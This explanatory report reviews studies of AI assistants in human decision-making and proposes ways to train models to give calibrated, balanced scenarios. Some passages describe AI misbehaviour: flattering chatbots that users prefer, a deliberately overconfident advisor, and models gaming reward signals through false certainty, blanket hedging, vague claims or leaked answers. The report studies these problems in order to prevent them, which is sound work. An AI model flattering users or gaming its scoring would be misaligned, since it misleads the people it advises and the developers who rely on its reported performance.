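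Experiments show that assistants can improve accuracy and help people avoid some well-known mistakes. People can also become more confident and satisfied, sometimes while their accuracy falls. The evidence that assistants help people make better decisions in their own lives is much weaker.

### Forecasting with a good adviser and a bad one

In the best-known experiment on accuracy, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions in November 2023, such as how many commercial flights would be in operation worldwide on 31 December. Everyone had to send at least one message to an assistant. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now three years old, which was told to work like a top forecaster, starting from base rates and giving ranges. Another group used the same model, but it was told to ignore base rates and be overconfident.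 A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

The table shows the average error, the gap between forecast and result, scaled so that questions in different units can be averaged. Lower is better. The last two columns give the error of each group's median forecast.

| Assistant | Individuals, six questions | Individuals, without Bitcoin | Group median, six questions | Group median, without Bitcoin |
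|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The careful assistant reduced individual errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that chance could explain. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant was a poor forecaster. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, all its answers were too high, by 13% to 471%, and each was further from the truth than the careful assistant's. An improvement in users' forecasts therefore doesn't prove that the advice they received was good.

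Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think more carefully. Many people may also have had no idea how large the answer should be. Someone who guesses that there are 1,000 flights a day would gain a lot even from a figure that is 46% too high. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The experiment also can't show how people would have done without AI, because the control group had a chatbot too.

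A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, distorted the comparison between the two assistants. Many answers were far too low, perhaps because people confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, and the overconfident assistant's high figures happened to help correct them. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

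Bad advice may also harm a group's combined forecast more than its members' individual forecasts. People who guess independently make errors in both directions, which partly cancel out in the median. An assistant that always guesses too high pushes everyone's guesses in the same direction. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the overconfident group's median forecast had almost twice the error of the control group's, although its members were more accurate on average.

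If millions of people consult the same few models, those models' biases could spread to their judgments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for this effect among forecasters on Metaculus and found no sign of it. But these forecasters are experienced, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign some of them to use AI.

Some newer models forecast much better than most of their users, which changes the problem. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with 78 people in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three, but each person gave their own forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. Some teams could use one of four models, which ranged from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people on those teams by how they had used the model. The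 table gives ordinary Brier scores.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |

The 42 people with a model averaged a score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming attributes this to their using the model to confirm what they already believed.

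The nine people who reasoned back and forth did best, but they were also more curious and more willing to admit that they might be wrong, so the pilot can't show that the back-and-forth caused their good scores. Even the weakest model scored 0.071 alone, so people who had simply copied their model should have done better than 0.104. Ming calls these results preliminary and plans a larger replication.

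### Broader lists and firmer opinions

An assistant can change how someone thinks about a problem without improving their prediction. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment in the journal *Strategy Science*, asked 348 people with business strategy experience to watch pitch videos for two start-ups. They listed the pros and cons of each and chose the one they expected to be more successful. The researchers randomly assigned who could use GPT-4o and who had a time limit, which made four groups.

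| | No limit, no assistant | No limit, assistant | Time limit, no assistant | Time limit, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of pros and cons | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chose the successful start-up | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

With the assistant, people considered more kinds of factors, such as costs and competitors, but listed fewer points about each. They also felt more overloaded with information and saw the lists as less their own.

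Neither improvement in the share who chose correctly was statistically significant. The gap of about ten points under time pressure could be real, but a larger study would have to confirm it. Everyone judged the same two start-ups, a water-filter bottle and a charging device, so another pair might give a different result. The researchers also told the assistant to use only information from the videos, which ruled out base rates for similar products. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared models' rankings of live Kickstarter projects with the money those projects raised, and found that the best models can judge start-ups well without a human partner.

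More information can also make people too sure of themselves. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. However, the study covered only one share over one month, and the more optimistic group might have been more accurate if the price had risen more.

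People may not notice when an assistant has this effect, or may even enjoy it. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which people consulted chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who used a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right, and they preferred it. Ming saw the reverse with a chatbot that asked questions and withheld answers. A larger share of its 30 users reasoned back and forth than in the main pilot, but they rated their satisfaction at only 1 to 2 out of 10. Their forecasts were not especially good either, and those who would probably have copied an answer did about as well as people with no AI.

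### Avoiding known mistakes

Decision quality is easier to measure when one option is clearly better. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, ran experiments of this kind with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Some participants had no assistant. Others received advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash only if they clicked for it, received it by default, or received prompts to reflect instead of answers.

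One question tested whether people stick with a worse option because they have already paid for it. In the scenario, they had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and a library then offered a better room for free. They couldn't get the hotel money back, so the amount they had paid shouldn't have affected their choice. Without an assistant, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid £300 than when they had paid £30. With an assistant that gave advice by default, the gap was 16 points.

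Another question tested whether people judge a decision by its result. A taxi driver chooses a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time over one that makes them late 15% of the time, but gets stuck behind a truck. Without an assistant, the share of people who chose the worse route for the next trip was 32 percentage points higher after this delay than after a first trip that went well. Advice by default reduced this difference to 10 points. The café owner could make the same mistake if the tram came on time and he concluded he should never pay for a break clause.

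BIT also asked people how many babies are born in the United States each day, after showing them either 100 or 50,000 and telling them the number was random. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without an assistant and by about 2,000 when people got an assistant's advice by default.

The assistant made one mistake worse. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive full package with print and online access. Some also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the full package, which can make the full package seem like a bargain. The decoy swayed people who received advice by default, but not people without an assistant. In BIT's tests, the assistant could warn that the decoy pushed people towards the full package and then recommend that package because it was better than the decoy.

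Many people quit when they had to interact with the assistant, which makes the results less certain. About 94% of those without an assistant finished, compared with 70% of those who received advice by default. Those who finished with the assistant may have been more patient, which could account for some of their better answers.

The benefits didn't carry over when BIT took the assistant away. People answered two more questions on their own, one about gym memberships that included a decoy option and one about a cinema ticket they had already paid for. Those who had received advice earlier did no better than those who hadn't. The gym question is a poor test of learning, since the advice had never helped with decoys. The cinema question is a fairer test, and its result suggests that a few minutes of good advice don't teach people to spot the same mistake in a new setting.

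An assistant might keep people more involved by starting from their own reasoning. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested this with 21 people who chose investment funds for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old investor. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked people to write down what they planned to do and why, then inserted comments into their text. The researchers call the second approach forward reasoning, because the user works towards a choice instead of checking one the assistant has made.

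The assistant that commented led to slightly better results but took more effort, while the one that recommended funds offered more new ideas. People were evenly split on which they preferred. The sample is too small to settle which works better, but an assistant could easily comment on a user's reasoning in the same way. It could ask the café owner which lease he is leaning towards and why, then point out that his reasons don't cover a future with a rival and no tram.

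### Conversations with a future self

A vivid story can make a future seem more likely than it is, but it can also make a distant result feel real enough to act on. People often treat their future self as a stranger. When predicting how they will feel, they tend to overestimate how long a setback will hurt and to focus on one feature of a new life, such as the salary. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people saved more for retirement after meeting digitally aged versions of themselves, and others in which imagining the future in detail reduced smoking and unhealthy eating.

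In those cases, most people would already agree which choice is better, so the picture only has to motivate them. The nurse's choice between Leeds and Bristol has no agreed answer, and a vivid picture of either city could make her favour it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested choices of this kind with 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each named a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to go to graduate school or start work. A control group thought about their decisions alone. The others spent 7 to 10 minutes talking to one or more animated versions of themselves, aged by 30 years and speaking in a copy of their own voice. Each future self had chosen a different option, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its memories. Some people also talked to a future self who had chosen a third option, which the system had generated.

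| Future selves | Change measured | Share who changed | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, option A | Moved to A | 18% | 8% |
| One, option B | Moved to B | 15% | 5% |
| Two, A and B | Changed between options | 34% | 11% |
| Three, A, B and a new option | Chose the new option | 20% | 3% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant by the usual standard. The 20% is eight people out of 40, and the control group received no specific new option to consider. A one-line suggestion without the face or the voice might have worked just as well.

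People can change their minds without deciding better. The future selves did no more than thinking alone to reduce people's inner conflict, strengthen their sense of control or connect them with their future. In Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, said it remains to be seen whether people stick with their choices. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds who was not involved, questioned whether the AI adds anything and wished the control group had talked to another person.

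The future selves also described only lives that had turned out well. According to Science News, the team avoided bad futures because imagining them can cause distress. This leaves out the downsides that someone needs to compare when deciding. Ruth Chang is developing a chatbot for hard choices that takes people through hours of exercises, including some on how each option might turn out well or badly.

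People valued the future selves' reasoned accounts of their lives more than their appearance or emotional detail, so an assistant may not need much descriptive detail. It could give the nurse an equally detailed scene for each city, with a benefit and a drawback in each, and state the odds separately. If she has already decided to save for a deposit, a vivid scene of her own front door would be less risky, because it could help her keep saving without influencing her choice of city.

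### When people take the advice

The most direct evidence on real decisions comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal issue involving health, work or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% had. But overall, the well-being of those who had discussed a personal issue was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. People's willingness to follow advice therefore doesn't prove that it helps them, though this result doesn't show that the advice was bad, since a career change may take years to pay off and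 one conversation is a small intervention.

Researchers can simulate the results of advice instead of waiting for them. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey, MIT) describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote requests for financial advice to recent models, including GPT-5.2. The researchers then calculated what would happen to people who followed the answers from age 22 to 89. The advice was mostly sound, and encouraged people to save more and spread their investments. But it told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings to live on.

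The models did better when the researchers wrote the requests themselves and included details such as income and savings. Requests written by women led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than those written by men. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what women and men wrote. The rest came from the model changing its advice when the researchers labelled the same request as a woman's.

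A simulation assumes that people understand the advice and follow it exactly. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study of medical decisions in which models that had done well on standard tests did much worse with real users. People often didn't know what to tell the model and struggled to separate good information from bad, and small changes in their questions produced very different answers. A fair test of the café reply would therefore start with the owner's first message, which might not mention how much he can afford to lose.

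## How could a model be trained to answer this way?

Many of the assistants in these experiments behaved differently only because researchers had given them different instructions. A developer who wants an assistant to build good scenarios for everyone, however they phrase the question, has to write down what the assistant should do. The developer then needs a way to score answers, so that training can make good ones more common.

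### What developers already ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec covers uncertainty, flattery and the user's right to decide. The October 2025 edition lists "predictions of future states" among the kinds of uncertainty an assistant may face (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" that doesn't change its position just to agree with the user. The company also treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if it would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant would break that rule if it knew the nurse's ward might close but described only the good outcomes of moving to Bristol.

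Two of the document's examples come close to scenarios. In one, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. In the recommended reply, the assistant admits it can't predict her response and offers to talk about how people rebuild trust. This reply is honest, but it doesn't describe any future the user could prepare for, such as one in which she stays but takes a long time to trust them again.

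In the other example, a user who plans to quit tomorrow asks for a resignation letter. The assistant remembers that the user is saving for a home, so it warns that quitting without another job could delay the deposit, and suggests alternatives. The warning is useful, but it covers only what could go wrong. It omits the possibility that the user, who is tired of missing promotions, might get one by leaving.

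OpenAI wants the assistant to help people decide without deciding for them. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, OpenAI recommends that the assistant begin with "Only you can decide what's right for you" and ask when the user's feelings started to change.

According to OpenAI's release notes, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October 2026 rewrite may also have removed some of the 2025 wording.

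In the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than Claude has. Anthropic also asks Claude not to flatter people, and to respect their right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning.

Neither company's text explains how to choose a set of futures, when to include one that is good in some ways and bad in others, or how to separate a scenario's probability from the reason for including it. That gap can affect testing as well as training, because tests built from a rulebook are likely to miss any behaviour the rulebook leaves out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it.

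### Forethought's draft

Forethought's draft guidance, written in April 2026 as possible text for such a rulebook, describes the assistant as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". When a decision is unusually important, the assistant can ask whether the user should make it quickly, alone or with the information they have. It can mention a bias, but should present it as one that anyone in the same position might have. If it brings up something the user didn't ask about, it should do so openly, for example with "One thing that I'll flag separately". It can disagree with the user's choice but should still help unless helping would cause harm.

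The author tried four prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compared the replies with what he hoped to see.

| Who is asking | The author's verdict on the replies |
|---|---|
| The head of an AI company, about pausing development | "Fairly bad": detailed strategy, but little about biases or how to make the decision |
| A senator's aide, about which health bills to support | A couple mentioned the benefits of a pandemic bill, but only in passing |
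| An OpenAI executive, about sharing computing power between teams | Too opinionated and detailed, with too few questions |
| A product manager, about a change of career | "Ok", but with too little about what lay behind the wish to leave |

The author set the standard himself, so his verdicts can help decide what to test but can't show how often assistants fail. He also worries that a model trained to question people's decisions might become preachy, or might question them even when they ask something small. His draft would help with assumptions because it encourages the assistant to ask about missing context, but it doesn't mention probabilities or mixed-value branches.

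### A proposed rule

The following rule covers all four behaviours in about 110 words. It is a proposal, and no developer has adopted or tested it.

> When someone asks about the future to make a decision, work out how likely each outcome is before describing it. Add a detail only if it could change their choice, and never use a scene as a substitute for evidence. Include futures with both good and bad aspects when they are credible, but don't invent a drawback or benefit for balance. State the assumptions that would change your advice if they were false, and say how to check them. For each future, say how likely it is and, separately, why you included it. If you can't estimate a probability, give the point at which the better choice changes.

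The first clause limits the rule to decisions, so it doesn't apply when someone wants a short story. The rule conflicts with the 2025 Model Spec's default of not giving percentages unprompted, unless the developer makes an exception for important decisions.

### How far a prompt gets

The method that takes the least work is to put the rule in the instructions that the model reads before every conversation. This could easily change the form of an answer, for example by adding a line that states the main assumption, but it is much less likely to make the probabilities more accurate.

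*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the others added one instruction. The table shows how much some of these instructions changed the Brier score in the main analysis, with negative numbers meaning improvement. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

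| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases it would happen | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Imagine scenarios where it does and doesn't happen | −0.007 |
| Be careful about overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

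Only the last two effects were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis, the gains from the first two instructions were also significant. Even if those gains are real, they are only about 5 or 6% of the average score. The scenario instruction made no clear difference, so these models showed no sign of the harm that working through scenarios did to Tetlock's experts.

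The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, also made the forecasts more extreme. They averaged 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control prompt. This may partly explain why they were less accurate, but step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50%, to about 17 points away, without making them worse.

Longer prompts didn't help either. In a second study with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the most promising instructions and also tested prompts from earlier research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. None was significantly better than the control. One prompt, written by skilled human forecasters, was significantly worse. It told the model to think of related events and work out the odds if each one happened.

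The models are now old, and their prompts included no news. Current models may respond differently, but a developer shouldn't assume that a well-written rule will produce accurate probabilities. For that, the model probably needs feedback on its forecasts.

### Scoring forecasts against what happened

The most direct feedback comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For forecasts, the steps are:

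1. Collect questions with a date and a clear answer, such as "Will the tram line have all its funding by 30 June?"
2. Give the model only information from before the outcome.
3. Have it forecast each question several times.
4. When the outcome is known, score each forecast and adjust the model.

The choice of score matters a lot. Suppose a model believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table shows its average penalty for stating different probabilities under the Brier score and under a simpler rule, where the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

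| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, the model does best by stating the 70% it believes, which makes this a proper scoring rule. Under the distance rule it does best by claiming to be certain. If the model believes q and states p, its average Brier penalty is

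(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on what it states, and that part is zero when p equals q.

A ranking that looks sensible can have the same fault as the distance rule. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose a developer scored these 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A model that was 70% sure would average 0.8 points if it answered confidently and 0.4 if it hedged, so training would teach it to sound certain. If a confident wrong answer scored −5 instead, answering confidently would average −0.1, and hedging would score higher. OpenAI doesn't propose any points, and it warns that the ranking is not a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

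Training on outcomes can work even for fairly small models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 110,000 questions, roughly 100,000 of them synthetic. When seven of its forecasts were combined for each question, the model had a Brier score of 0.193. It was about as accurate as o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and better calibrated. Under a simple betting rule, hypothetical bets based on its forecasts would have made a profit of $127, against $92 for o1's. Current models forecast much better than o1 did.

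This signal requires an outcome that is known while the developer is still training the model. The developer will have replaced the model several times before the nurse's two years in Bristol are over. Her signposts can be checked sooner, so the developer could score the forecast that her partner will have an interview by 1 March. But a model that forecasts interviews well can still misjudge what an interview means for the next two years.

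Outcomes also show only the path someone took. If the nurse signs the lease, nobody finds out how renting a room by the month would have gone. The developer could compare nurses who signed leases with nurses who rented rooms, but those who signed may have had more savings or more secure jobs. Outcomes also can't show whether a promotion was worth the lost evenings, or whether the assistant should have mentioned the ward closure.

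### Leaked answers

Developers can train a model on questions about past events so that they don't have to wait for outcomes, but the model's training text or news searches may reveal the answers. A model with access to an answer can safely give it a 99% probability. Training would reward this, and the model might then be just as confident about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Schoenegger and colleagues kept answers out of the training text by using questions settled in December 2024, at least five months after any of the models' training data ended. News searches are harder to control. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) used 150 predictions that a program wrote in February 2024 and checked them in October. But it estimated their probabilities with GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't release until May, so any news search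 at that stage would have had to leave out everything published after February.

The safest questions are about events that haven't happened when the model answers. Waiting for the outcomes is slow, so a developer could train on past questions and test the model on new ones. If the model is much more accurate on the past questions, leaked answers are a likely cause.

### Charging for odds that can't all be right

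Some mistakes are visible without waiting for any outcome. A program can ask the model for several related probabilities and charge it when they break the rules of probability:

penalty = max(0, P(A and B) − the smaller of P(A) and P(B)) + max(0, sum of the branches' probabilities − 1)

The first part enforces the conjunction rule, and the second applies to mutually exclusive branches. Each is zero when the model follows the relevant rule and grows with the size of the error.

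Suppose the model puts the chance that the nurse's partner is transferred at 60%, the chance that the couple buys a flat at 30%, and the chance of both at 35%. The chance of both can't exceed 30%, so the first part of the penalty is 0.05. If the model also gives the nurse's four branches 40%, 35%, 25% and 15%, they total 115%, so the second part is 0.15 and the whole penalty is 0.20. When the branches cover every possibility, the program should also penalize totals below 100%.

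The program should ask for these probabilities in separate conversations, because a model that sees them all together can correct the arithmetic. The program should also allow for small rounding errors.

The coherence penalty doesn't depend on what happens, so it works for events decades away but can't make a forecast accurate. A model could avoid the penalty completely by giving 50% for every question and 25% for each of four branches, regardless of the evidence. It could also avoid the penalty by giving every combination of events a probability of zero, unless the program also enforces a lower limit. For example, if A has a 90% chance and B has an 80% chance, the chance of both happening must be at least 70%. The penalty is therefore useful only alongside a score for accuracy.

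A system can also check coherence when it answers instead of during training. Soru and Marshall's system makes sure the probabilities of exclusive outcomes, such as each candidate winning an election, don't add up to more than 100%. Its Brier score was 0.186 on 72 predictions, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. The check probably explains little of that difference, because the system also collected recent news, averaged all the probabilities GPT-4o had considered, and used other predictions to correct its calibration.

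### Scoring what the reader believes

An assistant can give accurate, coherent odds and still leave the user with the wrong impression. If the reply to the café owner opens with a page about the first tram and ends with a table, he may remember the tram better than the table. A developer can test for this by scoring the forecasts people make after reading the reply.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. In their example, a doctor reads a model's note to judge which condition a patient has. If the note confidently names the wrong one, the doctor treats the wrong condition. If it gives one diagnosis a 60% chance and mentions two others, the doctor can plan for all three.

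The researchers began with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it in two stages. The first stage taught it to express confidence at all. For each topic, the model wrote many paragraphs, and a stronger model merged them into one summary. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J as the answer to a music question and 5% named Blur, the confidence the summary expressed in each answer matched its share of the paragraphs. The small model then learned to write such summaries itself.

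The second stage used reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question, without seeing the question.
2. A simulated reader gets the question and the paragraph. It lists the possible answers and gives each one a probability.
3. The model earns a reward that depends on the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

The main part of the reward is:

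log(probability given to the correct answer) − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

The first term is a proper scoring rule. With natural logarithms, it is −0.22 if the reader gives the correct answer 80%, −1.61 at 20% and −4.61 at 1%, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The second term is needed because the simulated reader's probabilities don't automatically add up to 100%. Without it, the reader could give every answer 100% and always get the top score. λ has to be greater than 1 because, if the probabilities already total 100%, raising each by 1% of its value adds about 0.01 to the first term, while the second term subtracts λ × 0.01.

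Band and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting too far from its first-stage version, to make it harder for the model to exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

The trained model's readers were much better calibrated than readers of similar models trained only to be factual, and their answers were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the model hadn't been trained on. Its calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had far more knowledge.

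The model also expressed uncertainty this way in biographies, which it hadn't been trained to write. It gave a 75% chance that the racing-car designer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and added that he might have been born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa. Admitting uncertainty doesn't help much if the right answer isn't among the possibilities given, and a set of scenarios can fail in the same way.

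For scenarios, a developer could replace the trivia question with one about whether something will happen by a given date. After reading a page about the nurse's move, the reader would estimate the chance that her partner transfers by June. If a vivid story makes readers too hopeful, their forecasts will be poor and the story will get a low reward. This signal is the most direct test here of whether readers mistook a vivid story for a likely one.

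Training with a simulated reader only works if that reader makes the same mistakes as people. A café owner may be swayed by a description of the queue outside, while a program that just picks out the percentages won't be. In Band and colleagues' study, human and simulated readers gave similar results, but they were answering trivia questions and had been told to ignore what they already knew. A developer would need to collect forecasts from people who had read vivid and plain versions of the same scenarios, and train the simulated reader on those forecasts.

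*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that doesn't use a reader. The model gives an answer and a confidence level, and training subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for being right. A wrong answer at 90% confidence then scores −0.81 and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01, whereas ordinary training scores both the same. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The method is simpler to run, but it can't detect a reply whose stated odds are right but whose story suggests different ones.

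Neither method removes the need for a known answer. The reader's forecast about 2029 is as hard to score today as the model's own.

### Grading with a rubric

No outcome or formula can tell a developer whether a branch contains a real trade-off or is worth including. Somebody has to judge that. Developers often ask people or other models to compare two replies, train a further model to predict those preferences, and then train the assistant to write replies that it rates highly. A rubric makes the comparison more consistent by breaking it into questions, such as:

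- If the stated assumption were false, would the advice change?
- Does a branch with both good and bad results involve something this user cares about?
- Would leaving out this branch change what a sensible person in this position should do?
- Does the reply give the probability and the reason for including the branch separately?

Foresight practitioners have rubrics of their own for judging scenarios, which a developer could borrow from.

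Models can grade millions of replies, but they can be poor judges of quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs a guesser could easily score 5 points above or below that. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (November 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it.

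Judging a research proposal differs from judging advice about a lease, but in both cases the grader has to decide what is valuable before anyone has seen the result. The rerun also suggests that a developer can't count on the next model being a better judge. Model graders are probably safer for narrow checks, such as whether a signpost has a date or whether the branches overlap. People should judge usefulness, and the developer should regularly check how well the model graders agree with them.

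Human graders have weaknesses too, such as trusting longer explanations more and preferring flattery. If users rate a reply as soon as they finish reading it, they could easily rate the story about the first tram above the table of losses. Forethought's test for challenging someone's thinking is whether the user would be grateful "either now or in hindsight", and an immediate rating can measure only whether they are grateful now.

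A developer can test whether graders are biased toward vivid replies by writing pairs of replies with the same facts, odds and advice, and adding a vivid scene to one of them. If graders consistently rate the vivid reply as more accurate or useful, they are responding to the scene. The developer can then correct for this preference, or have graders estimate the odds themselves before they rate the reply.

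### Blanket hedging

Penalties for overconfidence can make a model hedge too much. If replies are graded only on whether they express uncertainty, "many factors could affect this" earns full marks. Rewarding calibration alone doesn't prevent this either. Suppose a model forecasts 100 events, 50 with a 90% chance of happening and 50 with a 30% chance. About 60 of them will happen, so a model that gives every event a 60% chance is well calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the likely events from the unlikely ones.

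A proper scoring rule penalises a model that gives every event a 60% chance, even if 60% of the events happen. Its average Brier score is 0.24, while a model that correctly distinguishes events with a 90% chance from those with a 30% chance scores 0.15 (lower is better). A developer should therefore train on the full score and use calibration only as a check.

Vague claims are harder to catch because they are often true. Band and colleagues' first-stage model was more accurate on biographies than one trained specifically for accuracy, partly because more of its claims were imprecise. In a scenario, "your social life may change" would count as correct in almost any future. A grader can give that sentence no credit if it would be just as true of someone who stayed in Leeds.

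If the program scores only the probabilities stated in the reply, a model can also avoid a bad score by giving none. The program should therefore ask the reader for probabilities even when the reply doesn't mention any.

### One round of training

These signals could work together in a single exercise, which is again a proposal. A developer might proceed like this with a decision such as the café owner's:

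1. Write the owner's situation, including how much he can afford to lose, and have another model play him. His first message doesn't mention his savings, so the assistant has to ask about them or cover several amounts.
2. Have the assistant write several replies, using only information from before the decision.
3. Show each reply to a simulated reader, who chooses a lease and estimates the chance of events that will be settled within months, such as the transport authority confirming the tram's funding.
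4. Score those estimates when the outcomes are known, and charge the assistant for incoherent odds about the later years straight away.
5. Have people grade a sample of the replies for mixed-value branches, key assumptions and usefulness.

The reader's choice of lease adds a check that the other scores lack. If the owner could afford to lose only £100,000 and the reader chooses the plain lease, the reply has failed, even if its odds are accurate. The developer can mark the choice without waiting five years, because it is wrong given what everyone knew at the time.

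The developer still has to decide how much each score counts. If the forecasts count for nearly everything, the assistant may drop the 8% branch in which a rival arrives and the tram doesn't, because describing it hardly improves the reader's estimates. If the human grades count for too much, the assistant may return to writing vivid scenes. Finding the right balance will probably take trial and error, with people reading the replies after each round.

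## How do assistants' scenarios compare with those of foresight practitioners?

Developers who use practitioners' rubrics to train an assistant need to know which qualities earn high scores on those rubrics, and whether practitioners' own scenarios are good enough to copy. However, *Designing solutions for uncertain futures* notes that few people have studied how to assess scenarios, though many have studied how to make them.

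### How practitioners judge a scenario

In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) used criteria from the foresight literature to build a method for judging crisis scenarios. They worked with scholars and practitioners to test how closely different people's ratings agreed. The method rewards creativity as well as critical thinking, which suits crises because a team that imagines only familiar emergencies may not be ready for a new one.

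In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami judge migration scenarios by their completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. The table lists possible ways to check an answer to the nurse for these five qualities and for creativity.

| Criterion | What someone can check | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether events contradict one another, and whether the odds add up | Whether one event would really lead to the next |
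| Transparency | Whether the answer states its assumptions and sources | Whether the explanation is clear enough |
| Completeness | Whether a credible future falls outside every branch | How finely to divide the futures |
| Relevance | Whether leaving a branch out would change her best choice | How much she cares about each result |
| Plausibility | Whether its dated events happen about as often as the answer implies | Whether something that has never happened could happen |
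| Creativity | Whether she had already thought of it | Whether the idea is worth her time |

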